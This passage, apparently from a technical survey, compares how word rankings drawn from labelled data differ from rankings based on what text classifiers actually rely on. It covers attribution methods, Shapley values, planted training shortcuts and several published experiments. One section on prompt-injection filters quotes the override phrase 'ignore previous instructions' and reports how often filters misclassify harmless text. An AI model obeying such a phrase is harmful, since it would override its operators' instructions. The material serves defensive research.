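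They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On new texts with planted tokens, these classifiers were almost always right, while classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time. An attribution method's score is its precision, the share of planted tokens that it ranks first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair). These are the results for short film-review sentences, with BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in order):

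| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient times input found the single token in every text with the LSTM but missed it in 71% of the texts with BERT. Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The integrated-gradients figures for BERT use the mask token as the baseline. Using the padding token instead, which fills unused space in the input, reduced precision on the ordered pair from 0.71 to 0.14. Averaging the numbers in the gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision on BERT's single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each figure comes from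 a single trained network, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. The "eastwood" example also came from a BERT classifier, so their recommendation is some reason to trust the method that ranked the name first. But the method doesn't show which class the name favours, and an artificial token that always determines the label is a much stronger signal than any actor's name.

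Real texts contain other clues, so a classifier might ignore a planted word. Zhou and colleagues remove the other clues by giving 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then change every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these articles predict the label, so a classifier with 97% accuracy must be using them. In a network with attention, the articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. When only the articles in one half of each review were informative, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the weight over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. These results are a reason for caution about keyword lists built from attention weights, such as those of Shi and colleagues.

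Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on images. Both methods were often better at detecting a watermark that was present than at recognising that a missing watermark had led to a prediction. A text classifier could have a similar rule, such as predicting negative whenever "masterpiece" is missing. Inserting "masterpiece" into negative reviews would reveal this rule, but deleting words from them would not. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a dry run first, training a model that must use a known feature and checking that their attribution method finds it.

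A classifier may not use every feature planted in its training data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a test that expected attributions for both would have marked a correct method as wrong. They avoid this problem by setting the network's weights by hand. When the planted feature is a pair of tokens, Bastings and colleagues reduce the risk by also putting one of the two tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so a classifier that responded to that token alone would make mistakes in training.

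More recent work uses weaker and more realistic shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews by answering a prompt. They inserted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones, in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. They then measured how much the classifier relied on these names by swapping actors' names in the test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every test review that named the actor linked to the opposite label.

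The names also affected the classifier when not every review containing a name had the same label. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25), and 80% of those (about 20) had the same label, the wrong actor lowered accuracy by 4 points. These counts give a z-statistic of 3. Gardner and colleagues' threshold for SNLI was about 5, so a data-based screen that strict would have missed a name the classifier used.

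Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They replaced the internal activity caused by a planted name with that caused by a random name, one component at a time, and observed how the output changed. The effect came mainly from a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the later layers. These heads responded to the name and pushed the output towards a label before the network had processed the whole review. Copying the activity along this path from a review with the planted name into one with a random name reproduced 57% to 69% of the change in accuracy. They used this finding to build an attribution method that traces what such heads contribute back to individual words. Switching off the heads it identified greatly reduced the effect of the names, with little harm to the rest of the classification.

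*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions for classifiers whose inputs are 116 features from inside a language model instead of words. It compares each feature's attribution with the effect of changing that feature in the language model. SHAP's rank correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP had no significant correlation with the direction of the effect for either classifier, while the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. If the same holds for words, SHAP could identify some of the words that matter and still list them under the wrong class.

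## Why the rankings diverge

If a classifier makes no errors, its predicted-label ranking must match the data-based ranking, but its reliance ranking can still differ substantially. Some of the difference may come from attribution error. The rest has several possible causes, and a developer can often identify the cause by changing one thing and comparing the rankings again.

### Words that occur together

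Suppose "excellent" and "superb" occur in exactly the same 100 of the 1,000 film reviews, and 90 of these are positive. Both words then have the same value for every label score (for example, a PMI of 0.85 and a z of 8.0). A linear classifier makes the same predictions with any two weights that sum to 2, such as 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, so the penalty on large weights determines which two it uses.

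A ridge penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and a lasso penalty adds up their absolute values:

| "excellent" | "superb" | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 34 | 8 |

Ridge always gives 1 and 1. Lasso rules out opposite signs but penalizes the first three rows equally, so the result depends on details of the software. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves both results for linear regression. The argument also applies to logistic regression because it depends only on the predictions staying the same.

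Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. It can drop useless words, as lasso does, and it gives duplicates equal weights, as ridge does. Few real words are exact duplicates, but Zou and Hastie also show that highly correlated words get similar weights if the weights have the same sign. For two words with a correlation of ρ, the gap between the weights is then at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂, where λ₂ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The square root is 0.14 when ρ is 0.99 and 1 when ρ is 0.5.

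A developer can test whether a partner word explains a low reliance score by deleting both words at once. Deleting "superb" alone changes the classifier's score by 0 or 1 in the first and third rows of the table, but deleting the pair changes it by 2 in every row. If some reviews contain one word without the other, their labels also show whether each word is informative on its own.

### Interventional and observational Shapley values

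The classifier with weights of 2 and 0 ignores "superb", yet one common version of Shapley values gives the word half the credit for a prediction.

To calculate a Shapley value, one needs the classifier's expected output when only some of the words are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown words from randomly chosen reviews, whatever the known words are. The observational version fills them in from reviews that match the known words. The average score in the corpus is 0.2, since 100 of the 1,000 reviews score 2 and the rest score 0 (ignoring all other words). For a review that contains both words, the expected scores are:

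| Known words | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---:|---:|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "excellent" | 2 | 2 |
| "superb" | 0.2 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ in the third row. A reader who knows that the review contains "superb" can infer that it also contains "excellent", and the observational version includes this inference. Averaged over the two orders in which the words could become known, the interventional values are 1.8 for "excellent" and 0 for "superb", while the observational values are 0.9 for each.

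Researchers disagreed about which version is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version on causal grounds, and point out that the SHAP software used it in practice to approximate the observational values that SHAP's theory called for. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. Observational values require a model of how the features depend on each other, while interventional values require the classifier's output on unnatural inputs, such as a review with "superb" but not "excellent".

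Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version answers a legitimate question. Their example is a linear model, trained on US health survey data, that predicts the risk of death within five years without using body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while observational values gave it some and reduced the credit of the other features, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Observational values can therefore help find a model that has reconstructed a sensitive feature its developers left out.

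Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for questions about a particular model. They tested a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to the average. The test therefore confirms what the values measure, but we learn little from it about what applicants could do, because they can't change some features, such as their age.

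Their other example uses a model only as a means of studying a natural process. Using real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Ranking by observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by interventional values. An elastic net with interventional values worked about as well as the lasso with observational values, because the elastic net shared the weight among correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours.

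Chen and colleagues call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data". The second label is slightly misleading for a word list, because an observational ranking still depends on the classifier. It would give "excellent" and "superb" no credit if the classifier ignored both words and everything correlated with them. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) make a similar objection in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, and say that observational values are true to both the model and the data.

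Michiels and colleagues propose to report one observational value in two parts. They imagine the same model in a court and a hospital, where it uses only one of two correlated features: criminal record but not race in the court, and high heart rate but not obesity in the hospital. A defendant should learn that the model doesn't use race. A patient may want to know that obesity is correlated with a high heart rate, because losing weight could lower their heart rate. But that would work only if obesity affects heart rate, which a correlation doesn't establish. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes an earlier split into direct and indirect effects that accounts for cause and effect, but it requires knowing how the features influence each other. Michiels and colleagues avoid this requirement because such knowledge is often unavailable.

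The interventional part measures the effect of setting a feature while the unknown features vary as before. The dependence part measures what the feature's value reveals about the unknown features. In the film example, the 0.9 for "excellent" is all interventional and the 0.9 for "superb" is all dependence, so the split correctly identifies "excellent" as the word the classifier uses. But the interventional part for "excellent" is only half of the word's interventional Shapley value of 1.8, because that part is zero whenever "superb" has already revealed that "excellent" is present. The split is therefore better for telling whether the classifier uses a word than how much.

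### Words that matter only in combination

Correlated words usually rank higher by the labels than by reliance. Words that matter only in combination do the opposite. Fryer and colleagues give the simplest case, the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

Y = X₁(1 − X₂) + X₂(1 − X₁)

If X₁ and X₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then the label Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of X₁, and the same holds for X₂. Y therefore doesn't depend on either input alone, even though the two together determine it. Schwartz and Stanovsky's four short texts ("very good", "not bad" and their opposites) follow the same pattern.

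Fryer and colleagues generated 10,000 examples and trained XGBoost, a popular program that builds classifiers out of decision trees. It classified new examples perfectly. These are the scores for the two inputs:

| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dependence of the label on one input | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values of the dependence | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| SHAP values of the classifier | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| XGBoost's own importance score | 1 | 0 |

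The Shapley calculation credits both inputs because it includes the step from one known input to two, which is where all the information appears. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so they share the credit equally. The dependence score of 0.265 uses only the labels, so part of this difference comes from whether words are scored singly or together, rather than from whether the score is based on the data or the model.

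XGBoost's importance score is also model-based, but it is badly misleading on XOR data. An input's score is based on the improvement from the branches that split on it. A tree's first split improves nothing, so the input used in the second split gets all the credit and a score of 1. Which input that is depends on chance.

The rankings diverge in this way only if the classifier can represent the combination of words. A linear classifier on single words can't, so it would give both words weights near zero, and its ranking would agree with the data-based one. If a neural network uses a combination, deleting one of the words changes many predictions, in both directions. The developer can then count two-word phrases by label. If "not good" and "not bad" have strong scores of opposite sign while "not" has almost none, the combination explains the difference between the rankings.

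### Rare words and regularisation

A penalty on large weights can also lower a word's rank simply because the word is rare. To see how, suppose a linear model predicts +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and that no two of the words below occur in the same review. Without a penalty, the weight of each word is the average label of its reviews. With a penalty of strength λ, the weight of a word in n reviews with average label a becomes

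ridge: n × a / (n + λ)  lasso: a − λ/(2n), or 0 if this is negative (for positive a)

With λ = 20, the weights are:

| Word | Reviews | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| sublime | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| excellent | 100 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Spielberg | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

All five reviews that contain "sublime" are positive, so the word ranks first by PMI and by unpenalised weight. It ranks last under either penalty because it is so rare.

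The ranking also depends on the scale of the inputs. Zou and Hastie first rescale every feature so that rare and common ones have the same overall size. If the developer does this and then converts the weights back to the original scale, ridge shrinks them all by about the same factor, and "sublime" stays first. If the developer ranks the weights without converting them back, each word's unpenalised weight is roughly √n × a. For two equally common classes, this is the z-statistic, so "excellent" comes first with 8.0 and "sublime" falls to 2.2.

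Zou and Hastie show that as the ridge part of the elastic net grows stronger, the weights depend less on how words occur together. In the limit, each rescaled weight is the word's single-feature score minus a fixed threshold. The classifier then ranks words almost as a z-statistic computed from the training labels would. Close agreement between the two lists may therefore mean only that the developer chose a strong ridge penalty.

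If regularisation is the cause, refitting with a weaker penalty should increase the weights of rare words such as "sublime" and barely change those of common words. The vocabulary may also be a cause, because developers often exclude words below a minimum count, and a linear classifier can't use an excluded word. But classifiers don't always ignore rare words. The GPT-2 classifier that Eshuijs and colleagues trained responded to names that appeared in only 0.1% of its training reviews.

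### Knowledge from pretraining

Many text classifiers start as language models trained on a large amount of unlabelled text (pretraining). Developers then train them further on labelled documents (fine-tuning). Because of pretraining, a classifier can respond to words that it did not learn from the labels.

If "sublime" occurs in no training review, a linear classifier trained from scratch has no weight for it. A fine-tuned BERT may well treat it like "excellent", because pretraining gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. "Sublime" can then rank high among the words BERT relies on in the test set, although it is missing from any ranking based on the training labels. Comparing the two classifiers on the same reviews is a simple way to check this, because only the pretrained one can respond to the word.

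An experiment in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) suggests that attribution lists can depend heavily on the pretrained part of the network. The researchers used BERT and three related language models on four datasets, including film reviews and short biographies. In each trained classifier, they replaced the weights of the final layers, which turn the network's representation of a text into a label, with random numbers and left the other layers unchanged. They then compared the 25% of words with the highest attributions before and after the replacement, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets.

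They also compared pairs of fully trained classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of those final layers. The averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset are:

| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

When words were ranked by the length of the gradient, a classifier with random final layers shared as many top words with the trained classifier as a second trained classifier did. Much of that ranking must therefore come from the language model, the text or the method rather than from what the final layers learned from the labels. SHAP was far more sensitive to the change, but the overlap between the random and trained classifiers was still 29%, about twice the 14% expected for two random selections from a long text. The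 experiment doesn't isolate pretraining completely, because the part of the network that Zafar and colleagues kept may also have changed during fine-tuning.

A prompted classifier may have no labelled training set of its own. The developer asks a language model, for example, whether a review is positive or negative, and uses the answer as the predicted label. Labelled documents are used only to check the answers. The developer can still compute a data-based ranking from those documents, but the classifier didn't learn its use of words from their labels. If the two rankings agree, it is because the people who assigned the labels and the people who wrote the pretraining text use words in similar ways.

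The two rankings may disagree because the instruction leaves out a labelling convention. Suppose a company labels every review that complains about delivery as negative, even if the review praises the product. "Late" would rank high in the data, but a prompted model that hasn't been given this convention may treat the word as unimportant. Adding the convention to the instruction and running the model again would show whether this was the reason. Labelled examples in the prompt complicate the comparison because they are a tiny training set. So do public datasets, which may be part of the text the model learned from, in which case it may have seen the test labels.

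### Changes between training and test data

A classifier that has learned the training labels well can be out of date by the time it sees the test documents. Suppose 80% of the training reviews that mention "Spielberg" are positive. He then releases a film that many people dislike, and only 40% of the newer reviews that mention him are positive. The classifier still treats his name as evidence of a positive review. A ranking by the new labels puts "Spielberg" on the negative side, while the predicted-label and reliance rankings keep it on the positive side.

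Fryer and colleagues simulated this kind of change with numbers instead of text. Their formula for the outcome at time t is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + (1 + t/10)·X₃ + (1 − t/10)·X₄ + 46 minor features

An XGBoost model was trained at t = 0 and never updated. By t = 10, the effect of X₃ had doubled and X₄ no longer had any effect. The outcome depended more on X₃ and less on X₄ than before, which can be seen without any model. The model's errors also came to depend more on these two features than on X₁ and X₂.

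The errors depended more on X₃ than on X₄, and Fryer and colleagues suggest that X₃ drifted more. But the formula changes both effects by the same amount. More likely, the model slightly underestimated every effect from the start. This would add to the error for X₃, whose effect grew, and cancel part of the error for X₄, whose effect shrank. So a feature with a large share of the errors is worth investigating, but that share doesn't reliably measure how much the feature's effect has changed.

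The rankings can diverge because the data changed between the training and test periods. Comparing the model-based list with two data-based lists, one from the training labels and one from the test labels, distinguishes this cause from the others. If the model-based list matches the training list but not the test list, the data have probably changed. A random split of one collection into training and test documents won't reveal such a change, because both parts cover the same period.

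### Equally accurate classifiers that use different words

The classifiers that use only "masterpiece" or only "Spielberg" show that two models can be equally accurate and rely on different words. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a feature's importance can vary among good models. They first define the reliance of one model on a feature as a ratio:

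model reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled / expected loss without scrambling

A model's reliance on a feature is the ratio of its loss, a measure of error, after the feature is scrambled to its loss before. Scrambling gives each document the feature's value from another document at random. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that its loss doubles without the information. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model.

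Suppose the two film classifiers each misclassify 5% of a test set with equally many positive and negative reviews. Scrambling "masterpiece" raises the first classifier's error rate to 50%, so its reliance on the word is 10. The second classifier's reliance is 1. The range for "masterpiece" therefore spans at least 1 to 10, although the word has only one PMI. If the lower end were 3, every good classifier of that type would rely on the word, so this reliance would be a property of the prediction problem rather than of one classifier.

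Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a person will reoffend, whose workings are secret. They looked for models that predicted the score well and found that race, sex and their stand-ins were probably not its main factors. This assumes that at least one of their models used these features as much as COMPAS did. Calculating the range for neural networks was still an open problem, so researchers who study text classifiers usually train several copies and compare them.

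*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) is an early comparison across types of classifier. It covers linear classifiers, XGBoost, an LSTM with attention and BERT, trained to classify Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews, and genuine and fake hotel reviews. For one restaurant review, the linear classifier and XGBoost shared six of their top ten words by their built-in scores, while the linear classifier and BERT shared only "quick". With LIME, the linear classifier and BERT shared three words ("and", "fresh" and "favorite"). Over the whole test sets, the important words for linear classifiers and XGBoost were also more similar to each other than to those for the LSTM or BERT.

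Lai and colleagues often found no more overlap between two classifiers' important words when the classifiers predicted the same label than when they disagreed. For the fake hotel reviews, the linear classifier and the LSTM had less overlap when they agreed. Overlap was also generally lower in longer reviews, which probably contain more words that could support the same prediction.

The Rashomon effect alone can't explain these results. BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier on every task (92.2% against 80.8% on the film sentences), and its built-in scores were its attention weights, which can be a poor guide to what a network uses. The pairs of classifiers that Zafar and colleagues trained allow a cleaner comparison, because the two in each pair had the same design and data and made nearly the same predictions. The 65% overlap under SHAP means that the two classifiers shared roughly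 four fifths of the words in their top quarters. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ partly because of redundancy, since a review often contains several words of praise and any one of them may be enough to classify it.

The attribution method also contributes to the disagreement. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares copies of BERT trained from ten random starting points and reports that its method, ALTI, gives more similar attributions across copies than gradient methods do. This consistency doesn't show that ALTI is more accurate, because a method that always highlighted the longest word would be perfectly consistent. Ranking larger units, such as sentences, can also reduce the disagreement. In *More Than Words* (2021), two nearly equivalent classifiers had the same set of top sentences in 53% of cases, although single words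 were more stable than sentences on one of the datasets.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on models that perform equally well, distinguishes conflicting predictions from conflicting explanations. The distinction matters for word lists because retraining a classifier can change the ranking of words by how much it relies on them, while leaving the ranking based on its predicted labels almost unchanged.

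*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of variation in CamemBERT, a French language model trained to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The study compared copies trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix all the random choices in training. The copies had no significant difference in accuracy, and they were compared only on articles they all labelled the same way, but their attributions still varied. A logistic regression on features of the writing gave the same explanation every time but was less accurate. Its explanation is stable because its training has a single solution, so the stability doesn't show that other good classifiers would use the same features.

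Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated when training randomness causes large variation in explanations. They trained 200 copies of a language model for each task and calculated attributions by passing each prediction back through the network's layers to the words. They measured stability as the correlation between one copy's attributions and the average of the other copies' attributions.

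The study's simplest task used ten-word sentences, and the classes differed only in whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". All the copies of the classifier reached 100% accuracy, and their attributions were almost identical. "James" was then replaced with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Accuracy remained perfect, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7. The attribution method can only give credit to words in the text, and here the decisive word is missing. A data-based ranking would list almost nothing for the second class, while an attribution ranking would still list whatever words are present.

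Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks. Attributions were more stable for separating astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for separating French news from opinion. They think this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. This is plausible, but the French articles were also more than twice as long, and the French task used a different language model.

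A developer can test for this cause by training several copies with different seeds and comparing their reliance scores for the word. If "Spielberg" ranks high in every copy, the training data or the type of classifier probably encourages its use. If it ranks high in only some, a list from one copy is a poor guide to another. The results also depend on which random choices differ between the copies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied three of these choices separately, training 100 neural networks for each. On tables of numbers, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap of the top features more than changing the order of the training data or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The differences were smaller on images. Fine-tuned copies of a language model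 usually share nearly all their starting weights, so comparing only these copies may understate how much equally accurate classifiers can differ.

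## Experiments that set the two kinds of ranking side by side

Few researchers have computed a data-based ranking and a model-based ranking for the same classifier and compared them word by word. More often, researchers take the top words from one ranking and test whether the classifier responds to them. Most of the classifiers tested are fine-tuned versions of BERT or related models from 2018 to 2021, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the same tests would work on newer classifiers.

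### Words with strong label associations

In the most direct test, Gardner and colleagues gave a classifier single words as its whole input. They used ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. An SNLI classifier takes a caption and a hypothesis, so they ran each word twice, once as the caption with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty caption, and averaged the two probabilities.

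They assigned every word with at least 20 occurrences to the label for which its z-statistic was highest. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The low group is a sensible baseline because its words must have almost no association with any label. A word's shares under the three labels add up to 100%, so its highest z can't be below zero. Subtracting the low group's average also cancels any tendency ALBERT has to predict one label when the input is nearly empty.

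The high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The neutral group includes "for" and "to", but an average over 50 words doesn't show that ALBERT responded to these two in particular. High-z words also tend to be common, so part of the rise could reflect a difference between common and rare words.

On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, the rise was only 2.2 points for entailment. Gardner and colleagues think this is because RTE has about a hundredth as much data. But they also used a different classifier, RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more pretraining. *UNMASK* later found that RoBERTa does not rely on some cues that BERT uses.

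The inputs in this test are very unnatural. A single word with no second text has no correct label, but the classifier still has to return probabilities. It may rely on a word when that word is its only input, yet give it little weight in a full pair of sentences. Gardner and colleagues chose this design because swapping high-z words for low-z words in real sentences would make most of them nonsensical. They accept that the result may not fully reflect how the classifier treats the same words in context.

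Gardner and colleagues also cite indirect evidence from ordinary sentences. An earlier method picks out "ambiguous" training examples, for which a model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. The ambiguous SNLI examples had far fewer word–label associations than a random sample of the same size. So the associations seem to be concentrated in the examples that models learn steadily, as one would expect if models learn from those words. But those examples may also be easy for other reasons.

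Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested words in complete sentences. They studied filters that detect prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". To find trigger words, they ranked words by frequency separately in a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three security experts then removed words that didn't seem connected with attacks, leaving 113.

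GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of these words. The table compares how often several filters accepted these sentences, how often they accepted ordinary harmless text, and how often they caught real attacks:

| Filter | Ordinary harmless text accepted | Harmless text with trigger words accepted | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
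| Deepset | 34.1% | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 34.6% | 5.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.2% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.9% | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 90.8% | 86.7% | 79.1% |

PromptGuard rejected nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless text, so trigger words alone don't explain its 0.9%. The difference between the first two columns is a fairer measure of sensitivity to trigger words. It is 26 to 30 points for the first four filters and only 3 or 4 points for LakeraGuard and GPT-4o. This difference may also have other causes, because the two sets of harmless text differ in more than their trigger words. Removing "ignore" from each sentence and running the filter again would be a cleaner test.

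Li and Liu also trained their own filter. To find its weaknesses, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and retrained the filter from scratch with the new sentences included. The retrained filter accepted 87.3% of the harmless sentences with trigger words, up from 64.3%, and caught slightly more attacks (77.4%, up from 76.0%).

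This result gives some support to one-word tests, because correcting the words they identified changed how the filter classified whole sentences. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, apparently from the same instructions, so the filter may partly have learned to recognise their shared style as harmless. Retraining with sentences built around randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right words.

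### Toxic words chosen by PMI or by salience

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) came closer to a direct comparison in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They took the top words from a PMI ranking and from an attribution ranking and measured how strongly one classifier responded to each set. The classifier was BERT, fine-tuned to detect toxic comments by Wikipedia editors.

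For the attribution ranking, the length of the gradient was computed for each word in each toxic training comment. The five highest values in each comment were kept and the rest were set to zero. Each word's values were then averaged over all toxic comments, and the ten words with the highest averages made up the list. The PMI list was the ten words with the highest PMI with the toxic class. Both lists excluded words that occurred fewer than 20 times in the training data. A third list, from earlier research, had 13 identity terms, such as "gay", "muslim" and "black", that people had suspected of causing false positives for toxicity.

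Ebert and colleagues inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic test comments, and masked it wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones. These are the average changes in the probability of the toxic class:

| Words | Rise when inserted | Fall when masked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Top PMI words | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Top salience words | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The PMI words had a large effect, so a developer could have learned a good deal about this classifier from a simple count. The salience words had a larger and more even effect, with a standard deviation across inserted words of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the PMI words.

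The two lists of ten share five words, all swear words and insults, so the difference comes entirely from the other five on each list. The averages imply that inserting the five words found only by salience (including "stupid" and "idiot") raised the probability by 0.20 more, on average, than inserting the five found only by PMI (including "nipple" and "lick").

It isn't clear whether the PMI list uses ground-truth labels or the classifier's predictions. Ebert and colleagues describe it as measuring how a word's occurrence correlates with the label, which suggests ground-truth labels. But a footnote connects the list to the PMI scores in their other experiments, which use the predicted class. The classifier was 93% accurate, but only about 10% of the comments were toxic, so it made roughly seven errors for every ten toxic comments on the test set. The two versions of PMI may therefore have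 had quite different top words, although the error rate was probably lower on the training data.

The salience list also had an advantage because both lists were tested on the same copy of BERT whose gradients produced it. This is appropriate for finding which words that copy responds to. To learn about toxicity classifiers in general, a developer would need to test both lists on a separately trained copy, where the difference between them might be smaller.

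Word frequency is another possible reason for the result. The salience ranking averages over all toxic comments, counting zero where a word is absent or unimportant, so it favours common words. PMI favours rare words, even with a minimum of 20 occurrences. In the masking test, the salience words occurred 475 times and the PMI words 279 times. Ranking by z-statistic, which also favours common words, might have closed part of the gap without using the classifier.

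The small effect of the identity terms contrasts with the results of *UNMASK*, which examined news-site comments from the CivilComments dataset. When a language model rewrote these comments to remove racial or ethnic identifiers, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by an average of 48.5 points in one training run. But the rewriting also removed any other listed patterns in the same comment, including insults such as "idiot", so 48.5 is an upper limit on the effect of the identifiers. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect on BERT. Identity words therefore seem to have influenced this classifier, at least in some comments.

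A PMI list would have missed the identity terms. The ten words with the highest PMI with toxicity in CivilComments were all insults, and none named any of the eight groups annotated in the dataset. Identity terms occur in many harmless comments, which keeps their PMI with toxicity below that of insults. Such a word can still shift a classifier's score enough to cause errors on comments near its threshold.

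Single-word lists of either kind also hide differences between contexts. Ebert and colleagues' classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. But when they grouped all 487 test comments containing "gay" by their most salient words, they found clusters of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" were also important. They suggest that anyone adding harmless comments with "gay" to the training data should choose other contexts, because the classifier already handles these.

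### Numeric ratings in film reviews

Ebert and colleagues' experiment on film reviews shows what a ranking of single words can miss. They took 2,500 IMDb test reviews that another fine-tuned BERT had classified as negative. Of these, 245 contained a numeric rating, such as "4/10" or "3 out of 10". They represented each review by its five words with the longest gradients and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the reviews into five clusters.

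One cluster had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. Its precision was 0.98, meaning that 98% of its reviews had a rating, and its recall was 0.50, meaning that it contained half of the 245 reviews with a rating. Weighting the words in each review by PMI instead gave a best cluster with a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.19. That precision is hardly better than chance, since about 10% of all the reviews had a rating.

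This experiment calculates PMI with the predicted class, so it compares a predicted-label score with a reliance score, both of which are model-based. PMI with ground-truth labels would probably have done about as badly, because the classifier was 93% accurate and the two classes were equally common.

PMI failed because a number on its own is a weak sign of a review's sentiment. "10" appears in both "2/10" and "10/10", and "3" can refer to anything from a sequel to a running time. The whole expression "2/10" is probably very strongly associated with the negative class. A developer who counted short phrases might have found the ratings without looking inside the classifier, but would first have had to think of counting them.

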